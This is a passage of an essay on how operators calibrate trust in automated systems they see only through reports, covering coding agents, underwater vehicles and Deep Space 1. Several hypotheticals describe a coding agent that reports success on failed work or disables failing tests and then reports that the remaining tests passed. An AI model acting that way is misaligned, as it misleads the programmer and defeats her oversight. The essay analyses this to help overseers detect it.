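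An observer can learn how a machine works by changing something and watching what follows. This is far from foolproof, since most of the men in the first Tsukuba experiment couldn't tell a faulty display from a faulty pump. A programmer who sees only a report has the agent's explanation instead. "Refunds were wrong because the code rounded twice" is easy to follow, so she may think she understands the agent when she understands only the sentence. The agent may have traced the fault step by step, or settled on the first explanation that made the tests pass. She can still check what the stated cause implies. If double rounding was to blame, refunds of whole pounds should always have been correct, and old complaints will show whether they were.

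Statements of intent lose most of their value when the operator sees only reports. An operator who can watch a system can compare what it says it will do with what it does, as a passenger notices if a car announces a left turn and goes right. A programmer who sees only an agent's reports can compare its plan only with another text the agent wrote. If the plan named four files and the report lists three, she has something to ask about, but if they match, she still doesn't know whether the agent did what it reported. A statement of intent that first appears in the final report is even less useful, because the agent can describe whatever it ended up doing as its aim.

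### Trust in the work and trust in the reporting

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* quotes two definitions of trust that together describe the programmer's position. The psychologist Julian Rotter defines trust as the expectation that one can rely on another's word, promise or written communication. The definition by Mayer and colleagues concerns another's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The operator of a visible pump mainly needs to trust its actions. The programmer needs to trust both the system's actions and its reports, and one kind of trust may be warranted when the other isn't.

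An operator who has a single level of trust for each agent will probably misjudge either its work or its reports. Suppose one agent succeeds on 95% of its tasks and always reports success, even when it fails. Another succeeds on only 50%, but it reports success after 95% of its successes and just 2% of its failures. The first agent is much better at the tasks, but the second agent's reports of success are more likely to be true (98% versus 95%). The operator will have to redo about half of the second agent's work, but she will have a good idea which half.

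### What a success report is worth

Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *a* the chance that it reports success after succeeding, and *q* the chance that it reports success after failing. Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.95, and that the agent does 1,000 tasks. It succeeds on 700, reports success on 665 of those, and fails on the other 300. If *q* is 0.05, it also reports success on 15 of the failures, so 665 of its 680 success reports are true, or about 98%. If *q* is 0.5, it reports success on 150 of the failures, so only 665 of its 815 success reports are true, or about 82%.

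A success report can follow a success, which happens with probability *pa*, or a failure, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The chance that the work succeeded, given a success report, is the first of these as a share of the total:

P(success | success report) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *q* equals *a*, the formula reduces to *p*, and the report carries no information. The programmer was 70% confident before she read it and should still be 70% confident afterwards. This is the case for an agent that always reports success, and for an unreliable source in a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares that source to someone who flips a coin to decide what to assert. If *q* is greater than *a*, a success report is evidence that the work failed. The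 paper calls such a source "anti-reliable" and gives the example of a used-car dealer's recommendation.

The same formula in odds keeps the two objects of trust apart:

odds of success after a success report = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*q*

The first factor describes the work, and the second describes the reporting. In the example, the first factor gives odds of 7 to 3. The second multiplies those odds by 19 when *q* is 0.05, but by only 1.9 when *q* is 0.5.

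Identical reports can therefore deserve different levels of trust. The earlier agent succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 60% of unusual ones. If *a* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.5 for both, a programmer who reads "All tests passed" should be 97% confident that a routine task succeeded and 74% confident that an unusual one did. The 74% figure is too high if the agent misreports more often on harder tasks.

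The two kinds of reporting error also cause different problems, since a low *a* encourages disuse while a high *q* encourages misuse. If *a* falls from 0.95 to 0.7 while *q* stays at 0.05, success reports are still about 97% reliable, but the agent now reports failure on 210 of its 700 good results, and the programmer may discard those results.

### Why reports alone cannot reveal the success rate

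The programmer doesn't know *p*, *a* or *q*. She can count how often the agent reports success, but that share equals *pa* + (1 − *p*)*q*, a single number that depends on three unknowns. Even if she could be sure that the agent always reports its successes, so that *a* is 1, very different agents would look the same to her:

| Success rate (*p*) | Chance of a success report after failure (*q*) | Success reports per 100 tasks | True success reports |
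|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 50% | 90 | 80 |
| 50% | 80% | 90 | 50 |
| 0% | 90% | 90 | 0 |

More reports of the same kind wouldn't help the operator tell which row of the table she is in. A thousand would only give her a more precise estimate of the 90% reported success rate. If the agent never reports failure after a success, its true success rate can't be above 90%, but the reports don't set a lower limit on it.

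The operator needs outcomes to tell the rows apart. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) use the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability we can judge accurately only by comparing its results with who turned out to be pregnant. They add that this method assumes the eventual outcome is certain. That assumption is safe for a birth but less safe for refund code that has run for a month without a complaint, because the code may still fail in a case that no customer has encountered.

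### How trust can grow without evidence

*Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies for judging a source that people can't check. They can assume that the source is moderately reliable, say right two times in three, or they can judge it by how plausible its claims are. Under the second strategy, a person trusts a source more after it tells her something she already believed.

Collins and colleagues tested whether people adjust their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim is. Participants in online surveys read, for example, that Michael recommended drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough, or that he recommended Valium. Some read that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, others that he was a drug addict. People made the adjustment even in these minimal stories. The sources were imaginary people, so the experiments don't show how strong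 the effect would be for a coding agent that reports every day.

Erik Olsson's model, which von Sydow and colleagues examine, can be used to calculate how trust would grow. The model treats reliability as a single number *x*, the chance that the source is right, which is the same whether the work succeeded or failed. A person starts with some weight on each possible value of *x*. After a report of success, she multiplies each weight by *xb* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is her prior belief that the work succeeded, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight toward higher values of *x* if she already thought success more likely than not, and toward lower values if she thought it less likely.

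Suppose the programmer weights each value of *x* in proportion to its size, so that her average trust in the reporting is 0.67, and thinks each new task has an 80% chance of success. One success report raises her trust to 0.72. Ten success reports, each on a different task, raise it to 0.90, although she has checked none of them.

Using a single number assumes that the agent reports failures as accurately as successes, which rules out an agent that reports success whatever happens. That agent would be certain to produce ten success reports in a row, while a perfectly accurate reporter with an 80% success rate would do so only about 11% of the time. The ten reports therefore favour the agent that always reports success by about nine to one. If the programmer's 80% came from earlier success reports, she is using the reports as evidence of their own accuracy.

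This strategy also does poorly in simulations where its assumptions hold. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared simulated reasoners that revised their trust in a source with others that kept it fixed. The two groups ended up with similarly accurate beliefs, though those that revised their trust were slightly less accurate when the source was right more often than not. They were somewhat more accurate than the others when they began with accurate background knowledge, but still made large errors. So a programmer who knows how often such repairs usually succeed should judge the reports better than one who is guessing, but could still be badly wrong.

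Judging reports by plausibility can also lead to undertrust. If the agent truthfully reports that it took an hour to fix a fault the shop's engineers couldn't fix in a year, the programmer may find the claim implausible and trust its later reports less.

Like operators of visible automation, the programmer is likely to check less as her trust grows, and so to see fewer of the outcomes that could correct it. Those operators can at least watch the automation when they choose to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automation for the operator's attention, and the programmer uses the agent precisely to have time for other tasks. Reading the report more carefully wouldn't solve her problem anyway, because a false sentence can still look true on a careful reading.

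An event that doesn't depend on the agent's account can break this loop. A test that the programmer runs herself gives a quick answer, but only about the cases it covers, and it provides little independent evidence if the agent wrote it. Complaints come later and are one-sided, since customers who were refunded too little will write in, but those refunded too much may not. Physical results are harder to misread. If an underwater vehicle reports that it has surveyed an area, its memory should be full of sonar images, and its remaining battery charge should be about what the route would leave.

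She can learn more from one such event than from many reports. In the table above, a single success report that turns out to be false rules out the agent in the first row. A success report that turns out to be true is weaker evidence, because the third agent's success reports are also true 56% of the time. Each confirmed success therefore favours the first agent over the third by only 1.8 to 1, and five in a row give about 19 to 1.

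### False statements, omissions and lost detail

A six-line report on four hours of work can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose that three of the shop's 215 tests failed. If the agent reports that all 215 passed, the action log shows that the statement is false. If it instead disables those three tests and reports that all 212 remaining tests passed, the statement is true, but the programmer will draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the formula, an omission like this raises *q* just as a false statement does.

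Compression is different because every summary involves it, and a report that left nothing out would be the log. Honest human summaries also omit most of what happened. The agent might write that it tried the repair on sample orders, without adding that every sample order was in pounds. Perhaps nothing suggested that currency mattered until a customer in France got the wrong refund.

A workable test is to count a missing fact as an omission, rather than ordinary loss of detail, if it would have changed the operator's decision and the agent had reason to know this when it wrote the report. The programmer would obviously have wanted to know about the disabled tests. The currency of the sample orders is a borderline case, but leaving it out would be an omission if she had mentioned the French customers in her instructions. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent meant to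 deceive her.

Different checks find different faults. Comparing each sentence with the log will expose the false count of 215, but it won't show what the true count of 212 leaves out. Asking a standard question, such as which tests the agent changed or disabled, will reveal that omission if the answer is accurate. Neither check would reveal the problem with the French refund unless somebody thought to ask about currency. Operators who watch the work sometimes notice things they never thought to ask about, and they lose most of those chances when they see only a summary.

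### Don't managers rely on reports all the time?

The formula applies equally to people. A manager who reads that a subordinate has inspected a warehouse wasn't there either, and organisations rely on such reports. But the manager has reasons to believe the report besides its wording, and the question is which of them the programmer also has.

When an inspector reports on a warehouse visit, the staff there know whether the inspector came and may mention it. A programmer using a coding agent can check the action log and test results instead. These can be more reliable than colleagues' accounts because software recorded them as the work happened, but they help only if the programmer consults them. She might also ask a second agent to review the first one's work, but if both run on the same underlying model, they may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between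 two independent people.

The threat of sanctions also discourages people from filing false reports. An inspector who invents an inspection can lose her job and her reputation, and in some trades she can go to prison. A programmer whose agent files a false report can cancel her subscription, which hurts the vendor. The agent has no salary or career to lose, so whether that threat makes its next report more accurate depends on how the vendor trains it.

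Shared training helps people understand each other's reports, but it is easy to overlook because it usually works. When an inspector writes "inspected", her manager knows roughly what she did because both learned the same routine, and he may have done the job himself. A coding agent uses the same words as human engineers, but a programmer reading its report can't assume that it followed the routine a colleague would. "Tested" might mean that it thoroughly tried every kind of refund, or that it ran one script once. The programmer also can't assume that the same model wrote last month's reports, because the vendor may have replaced it under the same name.

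In some ways a machine is easier to check than a person. An operator can record everything an agent does, which few employees would accept. An experimenter can also give an agent the same job a hundred times, with known faults, and measure *p*, *a* and *q*, which nobody could do with a warehouse inspector. Sensible managers don't rely on people's reports alone, so the comparison with managers supports relying on an agent's reports only alongside such checks.

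### Trust as a continuing exchange

All of this treats the report as a single message that the programmer must interpret. In their review *Trusting Automation*, Erin Chiou and John Lee (2023) object to this view of trust, arguing that work on calibration has neglected the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation. They write that the goal is to support "a process of trusting" through automation that responds to people, rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. They organise this process around four concepts: the situation in which people decide, semiotics (how people read signs), the sequence of interactions, and strategy.

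In the refund system, the situation includes how much harm a bad release would do and how much time the programmer has. Semiotics covers what she takes "ready for release" to mean. Sequence matters because a warning in the first hour gives her more choices than the same warning in the fourth. Strategy concerns how each side adapts. If she rejects every report that mentions a problem, she may teach the agent to stop reporting problems, at least if its developers train it on her responses.

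Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that better information alone won't be enough. In complex work, each side will still know things the other doesn't, and people must sometimes make hard decisions whatever the system has communicated. The programmer has only six lines about four hours of work. She may also know about the French customers when the agent doesn't, and a report at the end won't tell the agent about them.

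Responsivity here means the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Under five working criteria, a responsive machine has the resources for the task, anticipates the person's needs, makes the division of work clear, understands the context, and puts shared goals first. The first criterion also requires a machine that lacks what it needs to make that known in time. Evidence for the criteria is still limited. A project team compiled them from known problems and then searched the literature for support, which it found more easily for some than for others. The team has yet to turn them into a scale and test it on people.

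For an operator who sees only reports, the relational view is more convincing as an addition to calibration than as a replacement for it. The programmer still has to accept or reject the code, and that decision depends partly on how likely the code is to work. An exchange can also raise her trust without giving her better evidence, because the agent's ready answers are only more statements from the same source. These statements help when they give her something to check, such as the name of a disabled test, or when they come early enough to change the work. For example, if the agent stops after an hour because it can't reach the payment company's test server, she can give it access, but if she first learns of the problem from line five of the final report, she can only decide whether to release the code without that test.

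## What has been learned from vehicles operated out of sight?

Operators of underwater vehicles and spacecraft relied on short reports long before anyone left a coding agent alone for four hours. The programmer could have watched her agent if she'd had time, but these operators can't watch their vehicles work. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so a submerged vehicle must communicate by sound, which is slow and easily interrupted. Spacecraft can use radio, but a signal takes more than eight minutes to travel the distance from the Sun to the Earth, so engineers can't respond to a distant fault as it happens.

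*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes trials using acoustic modems with a maximum range of 3,500 metres and a top speed of 13.9 kilobits per second. At that speed, a one-megabyte sonar image would take almost ten minutes to send, and a 200-character status message about a tenth of a second. The vehicle could run for 8 to 14 hours at 2.5 knots, but it would be out of range in about 45 minutes if it headed straight away from the receiving modem. A second craft on the surface can extend the range by picking up the acoustic messages and relaying them by WiFi, as one did in these trials.

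During a mission, the operator receives little more than the vehicle's estimated position, its progress through the plan and warnings of faults. The full logs and most of the sonar data are usually unavailable until the vehicle returns. She must therefore decide from the messages alone whether to abort the mission, even though the logs might have led her to a different decision.

She also has to interpret silence. Suppose a vehicle completes 95% of its missions. Poor conditions cause it to fall silent for an hour in 30% of the missions it completes, and it falls silent for an hour in 90% of the missions it fails. After an hour of silence, the chance that the mission will succeed is 86%. She would be far too pessimistic if she assumed the vehicle was lost, but a little too optimistic if she attributed the silence to the communication link and kept her estimate at 95%.

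### How REGIME writes a mission report

*Talking Autonomous Vehicles*, by Hastie, Liu and colleagues, describes REGIME, a program that writes updates during an underwater mission and a report afterwards. REGIME is separate from the vehicle and works from the mission plan, the navigation data (a series of positions, headings and depths) and the record of events and errors. It reads the recovered vehicle's logs after a mission and receives similar data over the acoustic link during one.

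The program first infers what the vehicle did from its track. In mine-hunting missions, it looks mainly for wide surveys, in which the vehicle travels up and down in parallel rows, and for close inspections of single objects. Hand-written rules classify the track in several layers. Each layer allows for mistakes in the one before, and the rules also allow for uneven rows and sudden jumps in the recorded coordinates.

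REGIME then compares the events it has found with those in the plan. After a mission, it does this with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to line up similar stretches of DNA. If the plan lists a survey, an inspection and another survey, but the track contains only the two surveys, the algorithm can match the surveys and leave the inspection unmatched. During a mission, the program has to identify events as they occur, so it skips this step.

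Finally, rule-based modules turn the results into sentences. One module describes the plan, and another lists the planned events that the vehicle completed. Others report unplanned events, the reason for an abort, logged problems such as thruster errors, and suspect sensor data. Users can choose what they see, because Hastie and colleagues found that different jobs require different information. Operations managers wanted a brief account of everything, while maintenance crews wanted only what had gone wrong or would help to train staff. That choice saves the crews time, but a crew that reads only about failures will have a poor sample for judging the vehicle's reliability.

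To test the first step, the team compared the program's list of events for each mission with a list made by hand. Event accuracy is 1 − (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of events on the handmade list, and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of events the program mislabelled, missed and invented. Mission accuracy is the share of missions with no such mistakes.

| Missions | Event accuracy | Mission accuracy |
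|---|---|---|
| 215 real missions, REMUS vehicles | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| 28 real missions, Neptune control software | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated missions | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulated missions with zones the vehicle must avoid | 94.6% | 84.0% |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because the team had tuned the rules on those 28 missions. The program made at least one mistake in 46 of the other 215 real missions. Reports based on those lists would be wrong about some event in roughly one mission in five, even though the vehicle did not word them.

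These mistakes are at least easier to study than a coding agent's. The same track always produces the same list, so an engineer can trace a mistake to a particular rule. The handmade lists also let the team estimate how often the program was wrong, whereas the programmer can't estimate how often her agent is wrong by collecting more of its reports.

REGIME still depends on the vehicle's sensors. It can flag a sudden jump in the coordinates, but gradual navigation drift produces a smooth track in the wrong place. A report that the vehicle completed its survey would then match the log, but the operator would be mistaken about which part of the seabed it had covered.

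Fifteen engineers and operators who worked with underwater vehicles tried the reports. One group saw only the sentences, while the other also saw a map of the vehicle's path. The questionnaire asked separately whether they trusted the vehicle to be doing what it should and whether they were confident that the reports were accurate. Both groups most often rated their trust in the vehicle 4 out of 5. The group with the map most often rated their understanding of what the vehicle was doing 5, compared with 4 for the group without it.

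So the map may have improved understanding without changing trust, but the groups were too small for a statistical test. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people can feel that they understand a mission when they don't. The test assumed a working link throughout, which real operators can't count on. Some participants asked to see where each piece of information came from, which would have shown them, for example, whether a sentence was based on the track or on an error message from the vehicle.

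### Questioning a vehicle with MIRIAM

With a written report, an operator can't ask follow-up questions. MIRIAM, which the same group built on REGIME, adds a chat window to SeeTrack, a commercial display with a map and a table of the vehicle's status. The operator can ask about the vehicle's plan, objectives, past activities and progress, and MIRIAM also sends unprompted messages about important events, such as faults (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018).

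MIRIAM, too, is separate from the vehicle. It regularly requests data from the vehicle's control software and stores it in a database. When an operator asks how a survey is going, one component interprets the question, another looks up the answer, and a third puts it into a prepared sentence. If no message has arrived for an hour, the latest figure in the database is an hour old.

In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) studied whether MIRIAM helps operators maintain situation awareness. They took the term from Mica Endsley, who defined it as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Their 16 participants had all worked on developing the original display. Each watched a recording of a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the chat window beside it. The experimenter paused the mission at set points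 to ask eight questions in all, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. After each answer, participants indicated whether it came from the chat, the display or both.

The participants answered 85% of the questions correctly on average, with individual scores from 62.5% to 100%. The typical participant used the chat for six answers and the display for four, with answers that used both counted once for each. This surprised the researchers, since the participants knew the display well and had never used the chat before. Those who used the chat more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams. The corresponding correlation for display use was −0.58.

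Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that chat can improve awareness compared with graphics alone. The design can't establish that, because every participant had both. People who paid more attention may have asked more questions and given better answers. The questions they had to answer may also have suited the chat, since several concerned facts that MIRIAM could look up directly. The negative correlation for the display adds less evidence than it seems to, because people who got more answers from the chat generally needed the display for fewer.

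The study didn't measure trust, but one participant thought that operators could use the chat to confirm what they saw on the display, and would then feel more comfortable making decisions. However, the chat and the display drew on the same simulated mission, so their agreement showed that MIRIAM had retrieved the data correctly but added no evidence that the data were right. An operator who treats the two as independent sources will become more confident than they should be.

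MIRIAM gave a suitable answer to 79% of participants' queries, or 86% excluding misspelled or out-of-scope questions. It could report a fault without being able to explain it. One participant asked what a "general electric fault" was and got no useful reply.

The sea trials revealed problems that hadn't appeared in simulation. Over six days in a Scottish sea loch, Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues connected MIRIAM to a real vehicle for the first time, and an operator on shore could question it during a survey. Simulated vehicles were always available over WiFi, so the software wasn't ready for one that lost and regained contact. The real vehicle's messages also had a different format, which affected its reported GPS position, although MIRIAM relayed the plan and objectives correctly. An operator who saw the wrong position could easily have blamed the vehicle, even if it was on course.

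### Do people trust remote robots less?

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) write in *Explain Yourself* that remote robots typically "instil less trust than those co-located", but the two studies they cite don't show this for operators. If it is true of operators, those who work with underwater vehicles would start out trusting them less.

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction* (2008), Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a video screen. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both conditions, but when it was in the room they were more likely to carry out an unusual instruction and kept a greater distance from it. The robot gave the instructions in this study, whereas a vehicle's operator gives them and wants to know whether the vehicle has carried them out. People may also have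 followed the unusual instruction out of politeness, since it is probably harder to ignore a robot standing in front of you. Even the people in the video condition could see the robot, whereas an operator can't see a submerged vehicle.

The other study, *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces* (Hastie, Liu and Patron, 2017), had no robot in the room. It compared two ways of following an underwater vehicle, through written reports alone or through language combined with a visual display. People understood what the vehicle was doing more clearly with the combined version, and how clearly they understood it was related to their trust. Distance was the same in both conditions, so this is evidence about the effect of how much an operator can see on a screen.

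*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experimental works and found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the same room as people than when they appeared on a screen. People responded no differently to a physical robot shown on a screen than to a virtual character, so Li attributes the effect to physical presence rather than to having a body.

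The effect of physical presence can be small. In an experiment in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), 60 people practised finding vehicles in radar images while a coach, either a human or one of two robots, urged them to continue each time they tried to stop. After first asking to stop, they continued for about 936 seconds if the coach was in the room and 700 seconds if it was on live video. This difference just missed statistical significance, but just reached it after adjusting for how long people had practised beforehand. The number of images they examined didn't differ significantly. Whether the coach was human had a much larger effect. People continued for about 1,292 seconds with a human and less than half as long with either robot.

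None of the comparisons between rooms and screens shows where people's trust was better calibrated. In the coaching experiment, the displayed scores were already above the pass mark, so the people who stopped sooner may have judged better. If the unusual instruction in the book-moving study was a mistake, the people who ignored the robot on the screen were right.

Lower trust in a remote robot isn't necessarily worse calibrated. An operator may trust a submerged vehicle less than a visible one only because she overtrusts the visible one. She has less evidence about the submerged vehicle because it is farther away, which is a reason to be less certain of her estimate of its reliability, but not in itself a reason to lower that estimate.

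*Trust Triggers* comes closer to addressing calibration, because it examined how trust responded to events. Anomalous sensor readings and other triggers noticeably changed people's trust, and Hastie and colleagues judged the changes appropriate. Whether trust changed by the right amount depends on how often an anomalous reading means the mission is failing.

### Deep Space 1 and its four tones

NASA's Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology, tried a much shorter kind of report. According to *Beacon Monitor Operations*, a page by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, onboard software summarised the spacecraft's data and determined its overall health. The software then selected one of four radio tones to indicate how urgently the craft needed contact with the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network. Small, cheap receivers could pick up the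 tones, which left the large antennas free for other missions. According to *Deep Space 1*, an article on Space.com, a tone could mean, for example, that the craft needed no assistance or that it needed contact with operators within a few days.

Four tones can carry at most two bits, far less than the programmer's six lines. They are easier to interpret, though, because engineers fixed their meanings in advance and could agree on what to do about each, while the programmer has to guess what her agent meant by "tested". It was also sensible to give good health its own tone, because if a craft transmitted only when it needed help, engineers couldn't distinguish a healthy craft from one whose transmitter had failed.

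The tone was still a kind of self-report, because the software that judged Deep Space 1's health was part of the spacecraft, whereas REGIME produces its text outside the vehicle. If the software overlooked a fault, it would send the healthy tone, and the engineers would have no reason to look further. They could find the error when they next downloaded engineering data, but the scheme was meant to make those downloads less frequent. The plan was to download the data only once every several weeks, so a wrong tone could go unnoticed for that long.

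*Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations* (Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues) describes the aims as fewer and smaller downloads and less routine analysis by ground staff. A later paper, *Lessons from implementation of beacon spacecraft operations on Deep Space One* (Sherwood, Schlutsmeyer and colleagues, 2000), reports that the approach had been validated in flight. That is evidence that the technology worked in space, but it doesn't show how much the engineers trusted it. An engineer might skip a download because she trusts the tone that signals a healthy spacecraft, or because another mission has booked the antenna.

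### When the reasons are missing

An engineer alerted by a tone may still not know why the craft acted as it did. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) describes a science team working remotely with a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. When the rover did little on its own, misunderstandings arose mainly because the scientists lacked information about its surroundings. As it made more decisions for itself, the problem was more often that the scientists did not know why it had made them.

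Suppose such a team asks for ten photographs and receives nine. The rover may have run short of power, met an obstacle or misread the command. The scientists should change the schedule in the first case, the route in the second and the wording of the command in the third. If they guess wrong, they may also draw the wrong conclusion about the rover, for instance that its camera is unreliable. Reports from a more autonomous rover therefore need to explain more, and a list of completed actions doesn't show why one is missing.

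A later version of MIRIAM was designed to fill this gap by answering "why" and "why not" questions. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had an expert watch videos of missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud, then turned the explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks why the vehicle has surfaced, for example, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission so far and gives the possible reasons. The wording of each reason depends on whether its probability is above 80%, between 40% and 80%, or below 40%.

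These answers are an expert's interpretation, not a record of how the vehicle's software reached its decision. The method works with any control software, even software too complex to inspect. But because a fellow operator supplied the reasoning, an answer can sound sensible to an operator and still be wrong about this vehicle on this occasion. In informal feedback, words such as "probably" seemed to reduce users' confidence in the reporting, although operators need an honest "probably" when the program isn't sure.

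### Awareness is not trust

Most of this research measured awareness or tried to improve it. Awareness is easier to test than calibration because an experimenter can check whether an operator knows, for example, the battery level. It helps with calibration when the facts the operator knows are relevant to the mission's success. A participant in the MIRIAM study who knew that the battery was too low to reach the recovery point had good reason to lower her trust in the mission. But an operator could answer all eight questions correctly and still not know whether the sonar images were clear enough to show a mine.

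Awareness and trust can also respond differently to the same events. *Trust, Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control* reports an experiment in which 95 people supervised several simulated underwater vehicles during a 30-minute survey based on data from field trials. They looked for anomalies in underwater images and corrected the vehicles' navigation when it drifted, a task meant to hold their attention. They reported their trust and awareness at intervals. The extra attention didn't improve their awareness, and their trust stayed stable despite the errors.

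The participants' stable trust may have been reasonable, even though faults lowered trust in the milk-plant experiments. If the participants expected some drift and could correct it each time, another instance gave them little reason to change their minds. To tell whether their trust was reasonable or they had failed to learn from the errors, an experimenter would have to compare their trust with how well the vehicles performed, including the drift that nobody caught.

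## Do explanations of intent and reasons improve calibration?

Explanations sometimes help operators tell good results from bad ones, but they can also raise trust in an untrustworthy system. Their effect depends largely on what they contain. A submerged vehicle might report that it will surface in ten minutes, that it needs a satellite fix on its position, and that it has a 70% chance of finishing its survey afterwards. These messages cover what the system will do (Sheridan's "explication of intent"), why it will do it, and how uncertain the outcome is. The operator can use the plan to warn nearby boats, the reason to judge whether surfacing makes sense, and the percentage to decide whether to book the ship for another day.

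Much of the research on explanations of intent and reasons uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the model's three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the features of the environment that help or constrain it. Level 3 adds what the system expects to happen and how uncertain that is. The levels correspond to the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

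The model doesn't separate the three messages cleanly. Intent appears in Level 1 as a plan and in Level 3 as a forecast, and Level 3 also includes the forecast's uncertainty. If an experiment adds all of Level 3 at once and trust changes, nobody can tell whether the forecast or the uncertainty caused the change.

### Adding one level at a time

Boyce and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second group also saw its reasoning, shown as the parts of the terrain that affected its choices. A third saw all of this plus the vehicle's projected status and the uncertainty. Trust, surveyed before and after the task, rose only in the second group. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation.

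So the display of reasons raised trust without any measured gain in awareness. It is unclear whether the rise was appropriate, because participants answered questions about the vehicle and didn't decide whether to accept its work. The uncertainty shown to the third group may have cancelled the reassuring effect of the reasons. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies based on the same model, similarly found that trust rose as the display revealed more but did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty.

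Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave participants a decision closer to an operator's. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants commanded a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for every mission. Each participant worked with all three levels of transparency, so the comparison didn't depend on one group being more trusting than another. Having two plans also makes calibration easier to measure, because participants who choose the backup reject the agent's first choice, and an experimenter can count how often they were right to do so.

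The US Army Research Laboratory ran a series of experiments on this kind of task in the IMPACT project. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, the researchers found that people who saw more of the agent's reasoning and projections were better at both accepting its correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones. This is good evidence of better calibration, because a general rise in trust would have led people to accept more incorrect plans too, but it comes from the laboratory's own summary of its work.

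### Telling people in advance why a system may fail

An explanation can also come before the work starts. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of an army training area and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. Participants trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. This explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

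An explanation of this kind is the same for every slide, so it can't help people tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it raises the share of answers that people accept from 60% to 80%, whether or not they are correct. If the aid is right on 90 slides in 100, people accept 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so the explanation mostly reduces disuse. If the aid is right on only 50, they accept 10 more of each, so the explanation increases misuse as much as it reduces disuse.

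Advance warnings can also change how people respond to a fault. Kraus and colleagues found that drivers' trust in an automated car recovered after it asked them to take over. They then ran a second simulator experiment with 47 drivers. They told about half the drivers that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop safely at the roadside. These drivers also experienced such a malfunction during practice. The car later malfunctioned for some drivers in each group.

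| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before the malfunction | Just after | After further driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with no warning (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Drivers with a warning (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The temporary drop in trust was statistically significant only for the drivers without a warning. The warned drivers may have already allowed for such faults, but then the warning should have lowered their trust beforehand, and it did not do so significantly. They may instead have learned in practice that a malfunction ended safely. The groups were also small, and a significant drop in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differed.

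Steady trust is a good response only if the system fails about as often as the warning led people to expect. A driver who attributes every stop to glare might not notice that a sensor is getting worse. A warning may help an operator who sees only reports more by telling her what to look for than by keeping her trust steady. A programmer who knows that her agent sometimes disables failing tests can compare the number of tests before and after each job.

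### A robot that reports from places its partner has not seen

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, put people in a position closer to the programmer's. Each participant searched eight buildings in each of three simulated missions. A robot scanned each building and reported whether it was safe, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died and had to restart the mission. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes reported dangerous buildings as safe.

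The robot's software estimated the probability of danger from its sensor readings and assumed error rates for those sensors. Templates then turned parts of this calculation into sentences. Some participants received only the verdict. Others also received the robot's confidence in it, such as "78% confident", or the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The explanations therefore came from the same calculation as the verdict, which is not guaranteed when a coding agent explains its own reasoning.

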